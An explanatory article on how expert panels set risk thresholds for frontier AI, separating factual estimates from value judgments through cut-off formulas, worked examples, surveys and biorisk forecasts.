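# Separating factual from value judgments when expert panels set AI risk thresholds

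## What an AI risk threshold contains

An AI risk threshold is a limit on the danger that a company or government will accept from an AI model before it takes further action, such as adding safeguards or withholding the model from the public. Most current thresholds concern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and large-scale harms, such as those from biological weapons or cyberattacks on infrastructure. Setting a threshold takes two kinds of judgment. A factual judgment is a claim about what is or will be true, which evidence could in principle disprove. A value judgment is a claim about what matters, how much it matters, or what risk is worth bearing. In practice, a single statement often combines the two, and readers can easily mistake this mixed judgment for a purely technical finding.

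Here is an invented but realistic threshold: *a model that lets a novice make a weapon able to kill 1,000 people must not be released without safeguards.*

### The novice, the weapon and the 1,000 deaths

Whether the model helps is mostly a factual question. Researchers can test it with a human uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. But someone has to decide what "without" means, and an experiment can't settle which comparison a company owes the public. The risk that a model adds to a baseline is called its marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. The same model can have a large effect or almost none depending on the baseline,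 because a novice who already has last year's chatbot gains less from a new model than one who has only library books. The paper also reports a concern that shifting baselines let total risk rise unnoticed while each release appears to add little.

The threshold doesn't specify how often the help would lead to an attack, which is also a factual question. It covers any weapon *able* to kill 1,000 people, however unlikely its use. Suppose one model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by one in 100,000, and another raises it by one in 100. The first adds 0.01 expected deaths a year and the second adds ten, but the threshold applies equally to both. How much a model raises the chance of an attack depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to carry one out and how well society has prepared. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds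 for frontier AI*, observed that companies seemed to focus mostly on whether large-scale harm was possible, not on how likely it was, which can make a limit stricter than the danger warrants. The threshold can also be too lenient, since it would allow a model that let hundreds of novices make weapons able to kill 900 people each.

The figure of 1,000 deaths is a value judgment. A toxicologist can estimate how many people a weapon would kill, but has no evidence that the threshold should be 1,000 rather than 100 or 10,000, or that it should count deaths but not economic ruin. Regulators in other fields have set very different limits for accidents that kill this many people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which a British body for the transport of dangerous substances treats a yearly probability of one in 10,000 as unacceptable, while a Swiss body for fixed installations and tunnels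 sets the limit at one in a billion. Some of the gap may reflect scope, since a limit that covers fewer scenarios should be stricter, but a factor of 100,000 is hard to explain unless the two bodies also differ in how much risk they will tolerate.

Writing a threshold around novices involves both factual and value judgments. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of a threat model, a description of who might do harm with an AI system's help. In one, the system enables cybersecurity experts to build weapons that only states could build before. In the other, developers with no security background use it to create automated attack tools. A threshold written around novices covers the second kind of case but not the first. There may be good factual reasons for this, such as novices being far more numerous or experts gaining less from the model.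 But it is also a decision to tolerate help to experts, perhaps because the same help is useful to legitimate scientists, and that requires weighing benefit against harm.

The last clause requires safeguards rather than a ban. Whether the safeguards would hold is a factual question that testers can investigate by attacking them. Allowing a developer to proceed despite the remaining risk is a value judgment, and some scientists have made the opposite one. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Someone could accept every estimate behind the invented threshold and still prefer that prohibition because they believe no benefit justifies the remaining risk.

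Even the word "released" involves a choice, since a limit on release leaves the company free to use the model internally. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make those decisions.

### Four ways of stating a limit

Safety regulators commonly define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The invented rule is a capability threshold. It is not a risk threshold by this definition, because it states a severity (1,000 deaths) but no probability. The field has no settled vocabulary, but the distinctions below broadly follow those that Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put to 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*.

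| Type of limit | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Computing operations used to train the model | 10^25 operations, in the EU's AI Act |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do, usually paired with the safeguards that this calls for | The invented rule about novices and weapons |
| Red line | A capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | No AI system may copy itself without explicit human approval |
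| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable |

Compute is the easiest of these to measure but the least reliable guide to danger. Regulators use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer review. They use the EU figure this way, as they did the threshold of 10^26 operations in a since-rescinded United States executive order. Capability is more closely related to harm, and developers mainly use it to set their thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as all built on capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls.

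Although people ultimately care about risk, capability thresholds are preferred mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Koessler and colleagues point out that estimators have to rely on modelling and expert opinion because there have been few past incidents. They add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company can test a capability by itself. Gekker and colleagues add a practical consideration, that experts should be able to agree from the test results whether a model has crossed the threshold, so that people argue while designing the test rather than when a release is waiting.

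Koessler and colleagues do not conclude that risk thresholds are useless. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much, then use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds in their decisions. (The cut-off comes from combining a risk estimate with a tolerance, the highest level of a stated risk that a deciding body will accept.)

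The experts surveyed saw a smaller advantage in measurability for capability thresholds than this reasoning implies. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), they gave a mean of 1.23 to the statement that a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate. The parallel statement about capability thresholds and the limits of model evaluations scored 1.21. Ziosi and colleagues also argue that capability thresholds make safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because the safeguards are not tied to a concrete accident or harm.

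Switching to capability thresholds doesn't remove the value judgment either. A company that allows the release of models below a certain capability level has accepted whatever risk those models pose, whether or not anyone has estimated it. Koessler and colleagues similarly point out that companies already make trade-offs about acceptable risk implicitly each time they develop or deploy a model.

### The Seoul commitment

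Anthropic and OpenAI published policies with capability thresholds in 2023. The practice became widespread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risk below the threshold.

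The phrase mixes fact and value. People can estimate, at least roughly, how severe a risk is, but calling it "intolerable" is a value judgment, and the phrase leaves out who makes it. The surrounding text leaves that judgment largely to the companies. They were to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", explain how they had decided on them, and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. They could base thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of deployment, provided that it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them, a condition that probably favoured capabilities.

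At the same summit, 27 nations and the EU signed a ministerial statement that made a similar promise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces threshold-setting for AI to this statement and the companies' commitments. The ministers promised to identify thresholds at which the level of risk would be "severe" without appropriate mitigations, and did not use the word "intolerable". Beth Barnes of the evaluation organisation METR used the terms even more loosely. In the UK government's press release announcing the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, she welcomed "red lines" that apply where adequate mitigation is missing. Under the survey's definitions, those are capability thresholds, because a red line applies regardless of mitigation.

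The promise to identify common thresholds had still not been kept well after the summit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that there was no single authoritative and universally accepted set.

### Expert panels and the tolerance for risk

Developers and governments use several kinds of expert panel when they set these limits. Companies recruit outside advisers to help design tests and interpret the results. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization run committees that write general procedures for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Governments and intergovernmental organisations appoint scientific panels. For example, the OECD Expert Group on AI Futures supported the OECD's 2024 *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Researchers also convene their own panels. Jackson and colleagues, for instance,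 drew on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance.

All of these settings involve two roles. Assessors estimate the risk, and a deciding body has the authority to say how much of it is tolerable. The same people can easily end up in both roles. Gekker and colleagues describe an example in which experts receive the results of an evaluation, analyse them and then decide whether to allow deployment. They present this as an ordinary working assumption, which suggests that the arrangement seems natural to people who build such tests.

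People chosen for their knowledge of pathogens, malware or machine learning may end up deciding how many deaths are worth risking for how much benefit, and outsiders may not notice because the decision is expressed in technical language. Knowing how likely a harm is does not give anyone a better claim to decide whether other people should bear it. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) points out that experts also have biases in how they perceive risk.

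The survey by Schuett and colleagues offers some support for the worry. When asked what should justify a risk threshold, respondents gave expert opinion a mean score of 0.63, about the same as thresholds from other safety-critical industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral (−0.02) about using the levels of risk that people accept in everyday activities such as driving. These scores are lukewarm, and experts could reasonably think that driving is a poor guide to AI. But respondents were mostly content for expert opinion to help settle a question that expertise alone cannot answer. They also agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, with a mean of 1.54, the second-highest of the 98 statements.

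Practitioners have raised the problem themselves. At the 2025 AI Action Summit in France, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held a workshop on thresholds with representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and several other organisations. The OECD's blog post about the workshop, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports that participants saw thresholds as answers to the question of how safe is safe enough, and therefore as "laden with value judgements". It adds that a bias towards quantification can hide how much thresholds stated as probabilities depend on such judgements. The post is short and does not attribute its points to anyone, so it is weak evidence of how widely participants shared this view, but it shows that the concern was raised at a meeting attended by companies that set thresholds.

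The US Federal Aviation Administration holds that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers can investigate whether an aircraft meets that limit, but no investigation established that one in a billion was the right limit, even though its precision makes it look like an engineering result. Some workshop participants doubted that frontier AI could have comparable numbers soon, given the scarcity of past incidents and the range of uses for general-purpose systems. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds.

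But leaving out the number can hide the value judgment more thoroughly. The invented rule about novices and weapons contains no probability that people could call too lax or too strict, as they could with one in a billion. Koessler and colleagues see a further advantage in stating the limit before the risk is estimated, because a company then finds it harder to decide that whatever risk it has estimated is acceptable.

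## How a risk estimate and a tolerance produce a capability threshold

Suppose a company can release a model freely or with a restriction, such as safeguards that stop it from helping with weapons. Let p be the probability that free release leads to a particular harm within a year, and L the loss if the harm occurs. The expected loss, which is the average over many such cases, is p × L a year. A restriction prevents a share e of that loss but causes a yearly loss of its own, K, which includes the useful work that people can no longer do with the model. The expected total loss with the restriction is K + p × (1 − e) × L a year.

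Restricting is the better option when this total is smaller than p × L, which simplifies to:

p × e × L > K

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the cut-off probability, p*, above which the company should restrict the model:

p* = K / (e × L)

The cut-off is high when the restriction is expensive, and low when the harm is large or the safeguards work well.

The cut-off probability, p*, is a risk threshold. The corresponding capability threshold is the lowest capability level at which p exceeds p*. Finding it requires estimates of p for models of different capability. These usually come from a risk model, which is a chain of steps from a model's capability to a harm, with a probability for each step. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of attempted attacks per year by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the harm from each success.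 They get the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities for the stages of an attack. A model that helps with one stage raises the chance of success, but that chance stays small if another stage remains nearly impossible. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

### Facts and values in the formula

The probability p and the safeguards' effectiveness, e, are factual. L combines fact and value, because comparing deaths with K requires putting a price on each death, which is a value judgment even when the price comes from an official table. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million as the value of a statistical life (the value of reducing risks by enough to prevent one death on average) for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department attributes the rise to changes in prices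 and real incomes.

An official price on a death leaves open whether every death should count the same. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites a dispute over the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's proposal to value a child's death at twice an adult's. One commenter, W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University Law School, saw "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach.

K also combines factual and value judgments. An accountant can estimate how much revenue a company would lose, but someone has to decide whose losses count. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) points out that a policy's costs to the public may differ from its costs to the policymaker, and that these costs can be political, social or psychological as well as financial. Koessler and colleagues add that company revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. A K based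 on revenue alone could therefore be far too low for a model that many biologists use in their research.

The cut-off p* depends on K, e and L, so it reflects factual estimates as well as values. Two people with the same values will choose different cut-offs if one thinks the safeguards are half as effective as the other does. The value judgments in the formula are the price put on a death, whose costs count, and any extra weight given to particular harms.

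Company frameworks can leave all of this unstated. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It used the word "sufficiently" where p* would go, without giving a number or a method for finding one.

A fixed limit on expected harm is more explicit, but it still implies a value for K. Anterola and colleagues compare the extra yearly harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks with a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Restricting a model whenever its expected harm exceeds $1 billion a year assumes that the restriction costs $1 billion a year and works perfectly. They don't derive the benchmark from the costs of restriction, and they acknowledge that the law applies it to single incidents, not yearly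 totals. Their central estimate for public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview is $67.9 billion a year, so to meet the benchmark, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They describe their inputs as illustrative and count no benefit from defenders using AI, so the estimate is more useful for demonstrating the method than as evidence about the size of the risk.

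### The cost of each error

The cut-off also has a more general form, based on the two errors that a threshold can make:

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

A false alarm means restricting a model that would have caused no harm, which costs K. A missed danger means failing to restrict a model that does cause harm. The loss is then L, but would have been K + (1 − e) × L with the restriction, so the error costs the difference, e × L − K. The two costs add up to e × L, so the general form again becomes K / (e × L). *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives an equivalent formula for any protective action that reduces a loss without eliminating it.

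Pauker and Kassirer published this rule for medical treatment in 1975 and built on it in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). A doctor who can't do any more tests should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds H / (H + B), where H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease and B is the net benefit of treating someone who does. H is therefore the harm of a false alarm, and B is the benefit lost when a real danger is missed.

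Their 1980 paper added the option of a further test, which has risks of its own, and this produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests first in between. An AI developer faces a similar choice about whether to run a slow and expensive human uplift study before deciding on a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could trigger an extra round of in-depth evaluations, so a high estimate need not lead immediately to a restriction.

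In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues show how much the value judgment can matter. Their formula has the same form as K / (e × L). They weight the harm of a treatment by how bad the patient considers it, then divide by the treatment's effectiveness. They apply it to rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. In the trial they used, clots recurred in 7.1% of patients on a placebo and 1.3% of patients on the drug, a reduction of about 81%. They put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%.

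For a patient who considers a bleed as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking if the risk of another clot is above 5.9%. The cut-off falls to 4.4% for a patient who considers a bleed three-quarters as bad, the reported typical view, and to 0.3% for a patient who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot. The trial data are the same in all three cases. A doctor who told a patient with a 3% risk that the evidence was against treatment would be adding an opinion about how bad a bleed is compared with a clot, which the patient might not share.

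Weather forecasting has a clearer division of labour. The forecaster supplies the probability of an event such as a heatwave, and each user compares it with the ratio of the cost of precautions to the loss they would prevent. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) treats this ratio as a characteristic of the user. The same forecast can therefore justify action for one user and not for another. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives a similar example about checking answers that may be faulty. If the chance of a fault is 30%, a review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%. The parallel with AI is incomplete, because a farmer who ignores a frost warning risks their own crop, whereas a company that releases a dangerous model puts other people at risk.

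### Four panellists and one vote

The numbers in this example are invented. A panel is considering safeguards for models that might help someone to carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. The safeguards would cost $200 million a year and prevent 80% of the risk. At $10 million per death, the loss is $10 billion, so the cut-off is:

p* = $200 million / (0.8 × $10 billion) = 2.5% a year

On these figures, a missed danger costs 39 times as much as a false alarm. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues express this kind of judgment another way, deriving the minimum risk that justifies a medical treatment from the number of patients a doctor would be willing to treat to prevent one bad event. In those terms, the panel would be willing to restrict up to 50 models for a year to prevent one attack, since 50 restrictions cost $10 billion.

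Some people think deaths in a catastrophe should count for more than the same number of separate deaths. This view may rest partly on a factual belief about further damage, such as overwhelmed hospitals. But suppose some panellists hold it purely as a value judgment and count mass death ten times as heavily. For them, L becomes $100 billion and the cut-off falls to 0.25%, so they would restrict up to 500 models for a year to prevent one attack.

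The panel also disagrees about the facts. A worried panellist and a sceptic give these estimates of p for four levels of capability:

| Capability level | Worried estimate | Sceptical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 10% | 1% |

Combining each set of estimates with each cut-off gives four possible thresholds:

| | No extra weight on mass death (p* = 2.5%) | Tenfold weight on mass death (p* = 0.25%) |
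|---|---|---|
| Worried estimates | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| Sceptical estimates | None | Level 3 |

In the top left cell, safeguards at level 3 prevent an expected loss of 3% × 0.8 × $10 billion, or $240 million a year, which is more than they cost. At level 2 they prevent only $40 million, so a worried panellist who gives mass death no extra weight would leave level 2 unrestricted. With the tenfold weight, the loss prevented at level 2 counts as $400 million, so the threshold moves down.

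Two panellists could therefore both vote for level 3 while disagreeing about the facts by a factor of ten and about the values by another factor of ten. If the panel recorded only their votes, they would appear to agree, and the panel couldn't predict how either would respond to new evidence or a decision about values. If new evidence showed that the sceptical estimates were right, the panellist with worried estimates, who gives mass death no extra weight, would no longer want any restriction, while the sceptic, who gives it tenfold weight, would stay at level 3. If a legislature decided instead that mass death should carry the tenfold weight, the worried panellist would move to level 2 and the sceptic would stay at level 3.

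Smaller disagreements about tolerance may not change the threshold. With the worried estimates, any cut-off from 0.5% up to just under 3% puts the threshold at level 3, so people whose tolerances differ by a factor of five could still choose the same level. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* recommends calculating the result for a range of cost ratios. Without putting a price on a death themselves, the assessors in this example could report that, on the worried estimates, safeguards at level 3 are worthwhile if they cost less than 2.4% of the loss from an attack.

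The example also holds K fixed, but more capable models are likely to bring larger benefits. If safeguards at level 4 blocked enough useful work to cost $1 billion a year, the cut-off for that level would be 12.5%. A worried panellist who gives mass death no extra weight would then restrict level 3 but not level 4. A single capability threshold makes sense only if risk grows faster than the benefits of free release, which may not be the case.

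The threshold also depends on the restriction. Suppose that withholding a model entirely would prevent all of the risk but cost $500 million a year. It would remove the 20% of the risk that safeguards leave, for an extra $300 million a year, which is worthwhile only if p exceeds 15%. If the panel puts no extra weight on mass death, it should use safeguards when p is between 2.5% and 15% and withhold the model when p is higher. Companies that require stronger measures at higher capability levels follow the same pattern, though they seldom explain it with a calculation.

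### The choice of percentile

So far each panellist has given a single number per level. A careful panellist would give a range, because nobody knows the yearly probability of such an attack precisely. Suppose the worried panellist's estimates are medians, so the true value is as likely to be above them as below, and it has a 5% chance of being more than six times as high. The 95th percentiles for the four levels are then 0.3%, 3%, 18% and 60%.

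With a cut-off of 2.5%, the threshold is level 3 based on the medians and level 2 based on the 95th percentiles. If the sceptical estimates have the same spread, switching to the 95th percentile also lowers the threshold by one level in the other three combinations, which includes moving from no restriction to a restriction at level 4.

In this example, each 95th percentile is six times the median, so switching from the median to the 95th percentile has the same effect as keeping the median and valuing each death at $60 million instead of $10 million. A committee could make this change by choosing a different spreadsheet column, without anyone changing their mind about the facts or mentioning the value of a life.

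Expected loss rises in proportion to p, so an assessor who is unsure of p should apply the expected-loss rule using the mean of the distribution, rather than the median or the 95th percentile. If the distribution is lognormal (skewed, with a long upper tail), the mean in this example is about 1.8 times the median, or 0.9% at level 2 and 5.4% at level 3. The threshold stays at level 3. A committee that uses the median is less cautious than the rule, and one that uses the 95th percentile is more cautious.

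A committee that uses a high percentile only because the harm is so large counts the same concern twice, since L already includes the stakes. The committee might also distrust the panel's ranges because experts can be overconfident. Overconfidence is a factual problem, so the direct remedy is a wider distribution. A better reason for the extra caution is a belief that people deserve more protection from dangers that nobody understands well. Koessler and colleagues recommend a margin of safety that grows with how consequential and irreversible the harm is. Adopting such a margin is a choice about caution, and the deciding body should make it openly.

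*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows that a person who takes precautions whenever the 90th percentile of forecast rainfall is above zero acts exactly like someone whose precautions cost a tenth of the loss they prevent. The percentile here is of an amount of rain, while the panel's is of a probability. In both cases, choosing a percentile also means choosing how to weigh needless precautions against failures to prevent losses.

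The same choice arises when testers measure capabilities. Anterola and colleagues propose extra safeguards for any model that can complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network at a rate distinguishable from zero, judged by the lower end of a confidence interval. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 3% to 56%. Using the lower end has little effect when the limit is zero, because the lower end of this type of interval is above zero after even one success. If the limit were 5%, GPT-5.5 would not need the safeguards if judged by the lower end, but it would if judged by its observed rate of 20%. If judged by the upper end, even a model that failed all ten attempts would need them, since its interval reaches about 31%.

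A tolerance is incomplete until someone says which part of the risk estimate's distribution it applies to. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) outlines a system in which developers model the risk and regulators compare the result with a tolerance set in advance. If the regulator in such a system announced a limit of 2.5% but no percentile, developers could choose the median and release models that the regulator had meant to restrict.

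### Is expected loss the right rule?

All of these calculations assume that the best policy is the one with the lowest expected loss, which is a contested ethical position. Koessler and colleagues point out that a method for judging whether risk is acceptable may reflect a particular ethical viewpoint, which people rarely state. Risk thresholds draw mainly on the principle of utility, which concerns total harms and benefits. Fairness and human rights can lead to different conclusions.

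One objection is that expected loss adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Suppose that a restriction would cost a company and its customers $300 million a year and prevent 20 expected deaths, a benefit of $200 million if preventing each death is valued at $10 million. Anyone applying the rule would reject the restriction, even if the people at risk had never used the model, gained nothing from it and never agreed to the danger.

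Another objection is that the rule gives no extra weight to the worst outcomes. It treats a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths as equivalent to ten certain deaths. Some regulators reject that equivalence. For example, the Dutch nuclear authority's limit on accidents becomes 100 times stricter when deaths rise tenfold. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) compares the cut-off that minimises average loss with the one that minimises average loss in the worst cases. The two coincide only if the ratio between the losses from the two errors is the same in the worst cases as on average. That seems unlikely for AI catastrophes, where the harm could be far larger than average while the loss from the restriction stays much the same.

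Djulbegovic and colleagues report some evidence that theories based on regret fit doctors' own treatment thresholds better than expected utility does. How doctors behave doesn't establish how they ought to decide, but it suggests that thoughtful people don't find the standard rule obvious.

The usual reply is that the formula can be adjusted to address many of these concerns, as with the tenfold weight on mass death. A deciding body could also give more weight to harms that fall on people who don't benefit from the model, or set stricter limits to protect vulnerable groups, as US regulators of oil and gas facilities do for schools, hospitals and prisons. The body could also rule out some outcomes absolutely and apply the formula only to the rest. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm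 guarantees against particular events.

But some views need a red line instead of a weight. Someone who believes that no company may impose any risk of mass death on people who haven't consented would reject every finite value of L. An infinite value would make the cut-off zero, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance would require a restriction, no matter what had to be given up.

Factual and value judgments still need to be separated under rules other than expected loss. Any rule that depends on the probability of a harm, p, requires a factual estimate of p, but no such estimate can establish which rule to use. That choice is a value judgment, like the price of a death, and assessors who apply expected loss by default make it for the deciding body.

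## Asking experts only for probabilities

The cut-off formula needs an estimate of p, the probability of harm, that doesn't already contain the assessors' views about how much risk is acceptable. Whether assessors can supply one depends a good deal on the wording of the question. Here is an invented bad one:

*How likely is it that advanced AI will soon pose a significant risk of a dangerous biological attack?*

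Suppose two experts both put the yearly chance of such an attack at one in 500. One considers that significant and answers 95%, while the other considers it small and answers 5%. They agree completely about the facts, and the gap between their answers reflects only their tolerance for risk. "Advanced", "soon" and "dangerous" cause similar trouble, because each expert has to choose a meaning before answering. A better version is:

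*Suppose that a randomised trial published before 2028 finds that 25% of novices with an AI model complete a listed set of laboratory tasks, compared with 5% of novices with only the internet. What is the probability that a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, will begin in 2029 and kill more than 100,000 people within a year?*

This question specifies an event, a date, a countable severity and a condition on what AI can do. It contains no word like "significant" or "unacceptable" that would invite opinions about how much risk to tolerate. An expert who wants to ban the technology and one who thinks its medical benefits justify almost any risk could give the same answer.

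The question needs a judge, such as a panel appointed in advance, because scientists can disagree for years about how an epidemic began, as they have with Covid-19. It also helps to ask for the probability at several severities, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Otherwise, whoever writes the question decides which level of harm the deciding body hears about.

Experts should also answer the question again, this time assuming the trial finds no difference between the groups. The gap between their two answers suggests how much the capability matters, but it doesn't isolate the capability's effect. If novices did this well by 2028, AI would probably have advanced quickly in other ways too, and some of those advances could themselves raise or lower the risk. A company that wants to know the effect of releasing a particular model has to ask experts about that release, with everything else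 held fixed.

Precision can also make a question less relevant. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of extinction forecasts, gives an example from the forecasting site Metaculus, where more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96% that AI would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. The question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The essay accepts the forecast on that definition but calls the definition too watered down to mean much for policy. The condition in the question about novices has the same weakness if the listed tasks are a poor guide to what an attacker would have to do.

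### Dividing a scenario among experts

An expert who answers the whole question alone can still start from the policy they want and work backwards to a probability. A risk model makes this harder because different people can estimate different steps. Touzet and colleagues treat an AI system's score on a capability test as an input to the risk model, since no one can tell from the score alone who would misuse the system or what else would have to happen for them to succeed.

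The figures below are invented. They concern the attack that kills 1,000 people. The imaginary panel's cut-off for that attack was 2.5% a year if the panel gave no extra weight to mass death.

| Question | Who answers it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How many people a year will try to make such a weapon with an AI model's help? | Terrorism analysts | 2 |
| What share of them will obtain the materials before anyone stops them? | Specialists in policing and supply controls | 20% |
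| What share of those with the materials will make a working weapon? | Laboratory scientists | 15% |
| What share of those with a working weapon will kill 1,000 people or more? | Emergency planners | 10% |

Multiplying the four estimates gives 0.006 successful attacks a year, or a yearly probability of about 0.6%, which is below the 2.5% cut-off. A laboratory scientist who wanted safeguards anyway would have to answer 62.5% instead of 15% to reach the cut-off, but can't work that out without seeing the other estimates. The scientist can still raise the result, since doubling any estimate doubles it, but doesn't know how much of an increase is needed or whether the result is already above the cut-off. This only works if someone else does the multiplication and the assessors submit their answers before seeing the result.

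Dividing the work does not protect against a bias that all the assessors share. If everyone in the example doubled their estimate to be on the safe side, the total would be 16 times as high, or 9.6%. None would have exaggerated very much, but the panel would go from recommending no safeguards to recommending them by a wide margin.

The steps may also depend on one another. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled and has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of two steps, while the others have a 1% chance at each. On average, 5.9% of attackers succeed at each step. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.35%, but the true share who succeed at both is 2.5%, about seven times as high, because the people who complete one step are mostly the skilled ones. Asking the second expert only about attackers who have already completed the first step, as in the table, avoids this error. The right answer is then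 43%, which an expert thinking about the average attacker would probably never give. Touzet and colleagues warn that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

Even with this division of labour, whoever lists the steps can influence the result. If the list leaves out a route to the harm, such as stealing a weapon instead of making one, the total will be lower even though nobody gave a low estimate.

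*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a simple risk model to convert test results into yearly risk, drawing on historical cases, expert judgment and comparisons with similar events. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also produces significant results in a study of the operational side of an attack. The report concludes that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median ranges, though with high uncertainty.

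The author equates the result to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damages. This values each death at $12 million, close to official American values for a statistical life. A decision-making body that wanted to use a different value would have to start from the estimated number of deaths.

### The 2025 forecasts of human-caused epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute put questions of this kind to 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters who were invited for their strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the study as the largest ever of expert views on how large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) might enable the use of bioweapons. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology,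 and the rest in one of the two. Most (78%) held a doctorate.

The main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then considered how their forecasts would change in 13 scenarios about what LLMs could do. One scenario involved the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot virology experiments. For other scenarios, the institute asked participants to assume that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus, and to say how much various safeguards would reduce the risk.

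| Condition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures removed about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. An AI company couldn't credit its own safeguards with all of that reduction, because the screening depends on governments and a different industry.

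Nothing in these questions required the experts to decide whether 1.5% was too high. A deciding body can combine the figures with its own tolerance. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, for example, amounts to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, because the question counts only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. (This is a rough figure, since it treats the median expert's answers as the probabilities and ignores the spread around them.)

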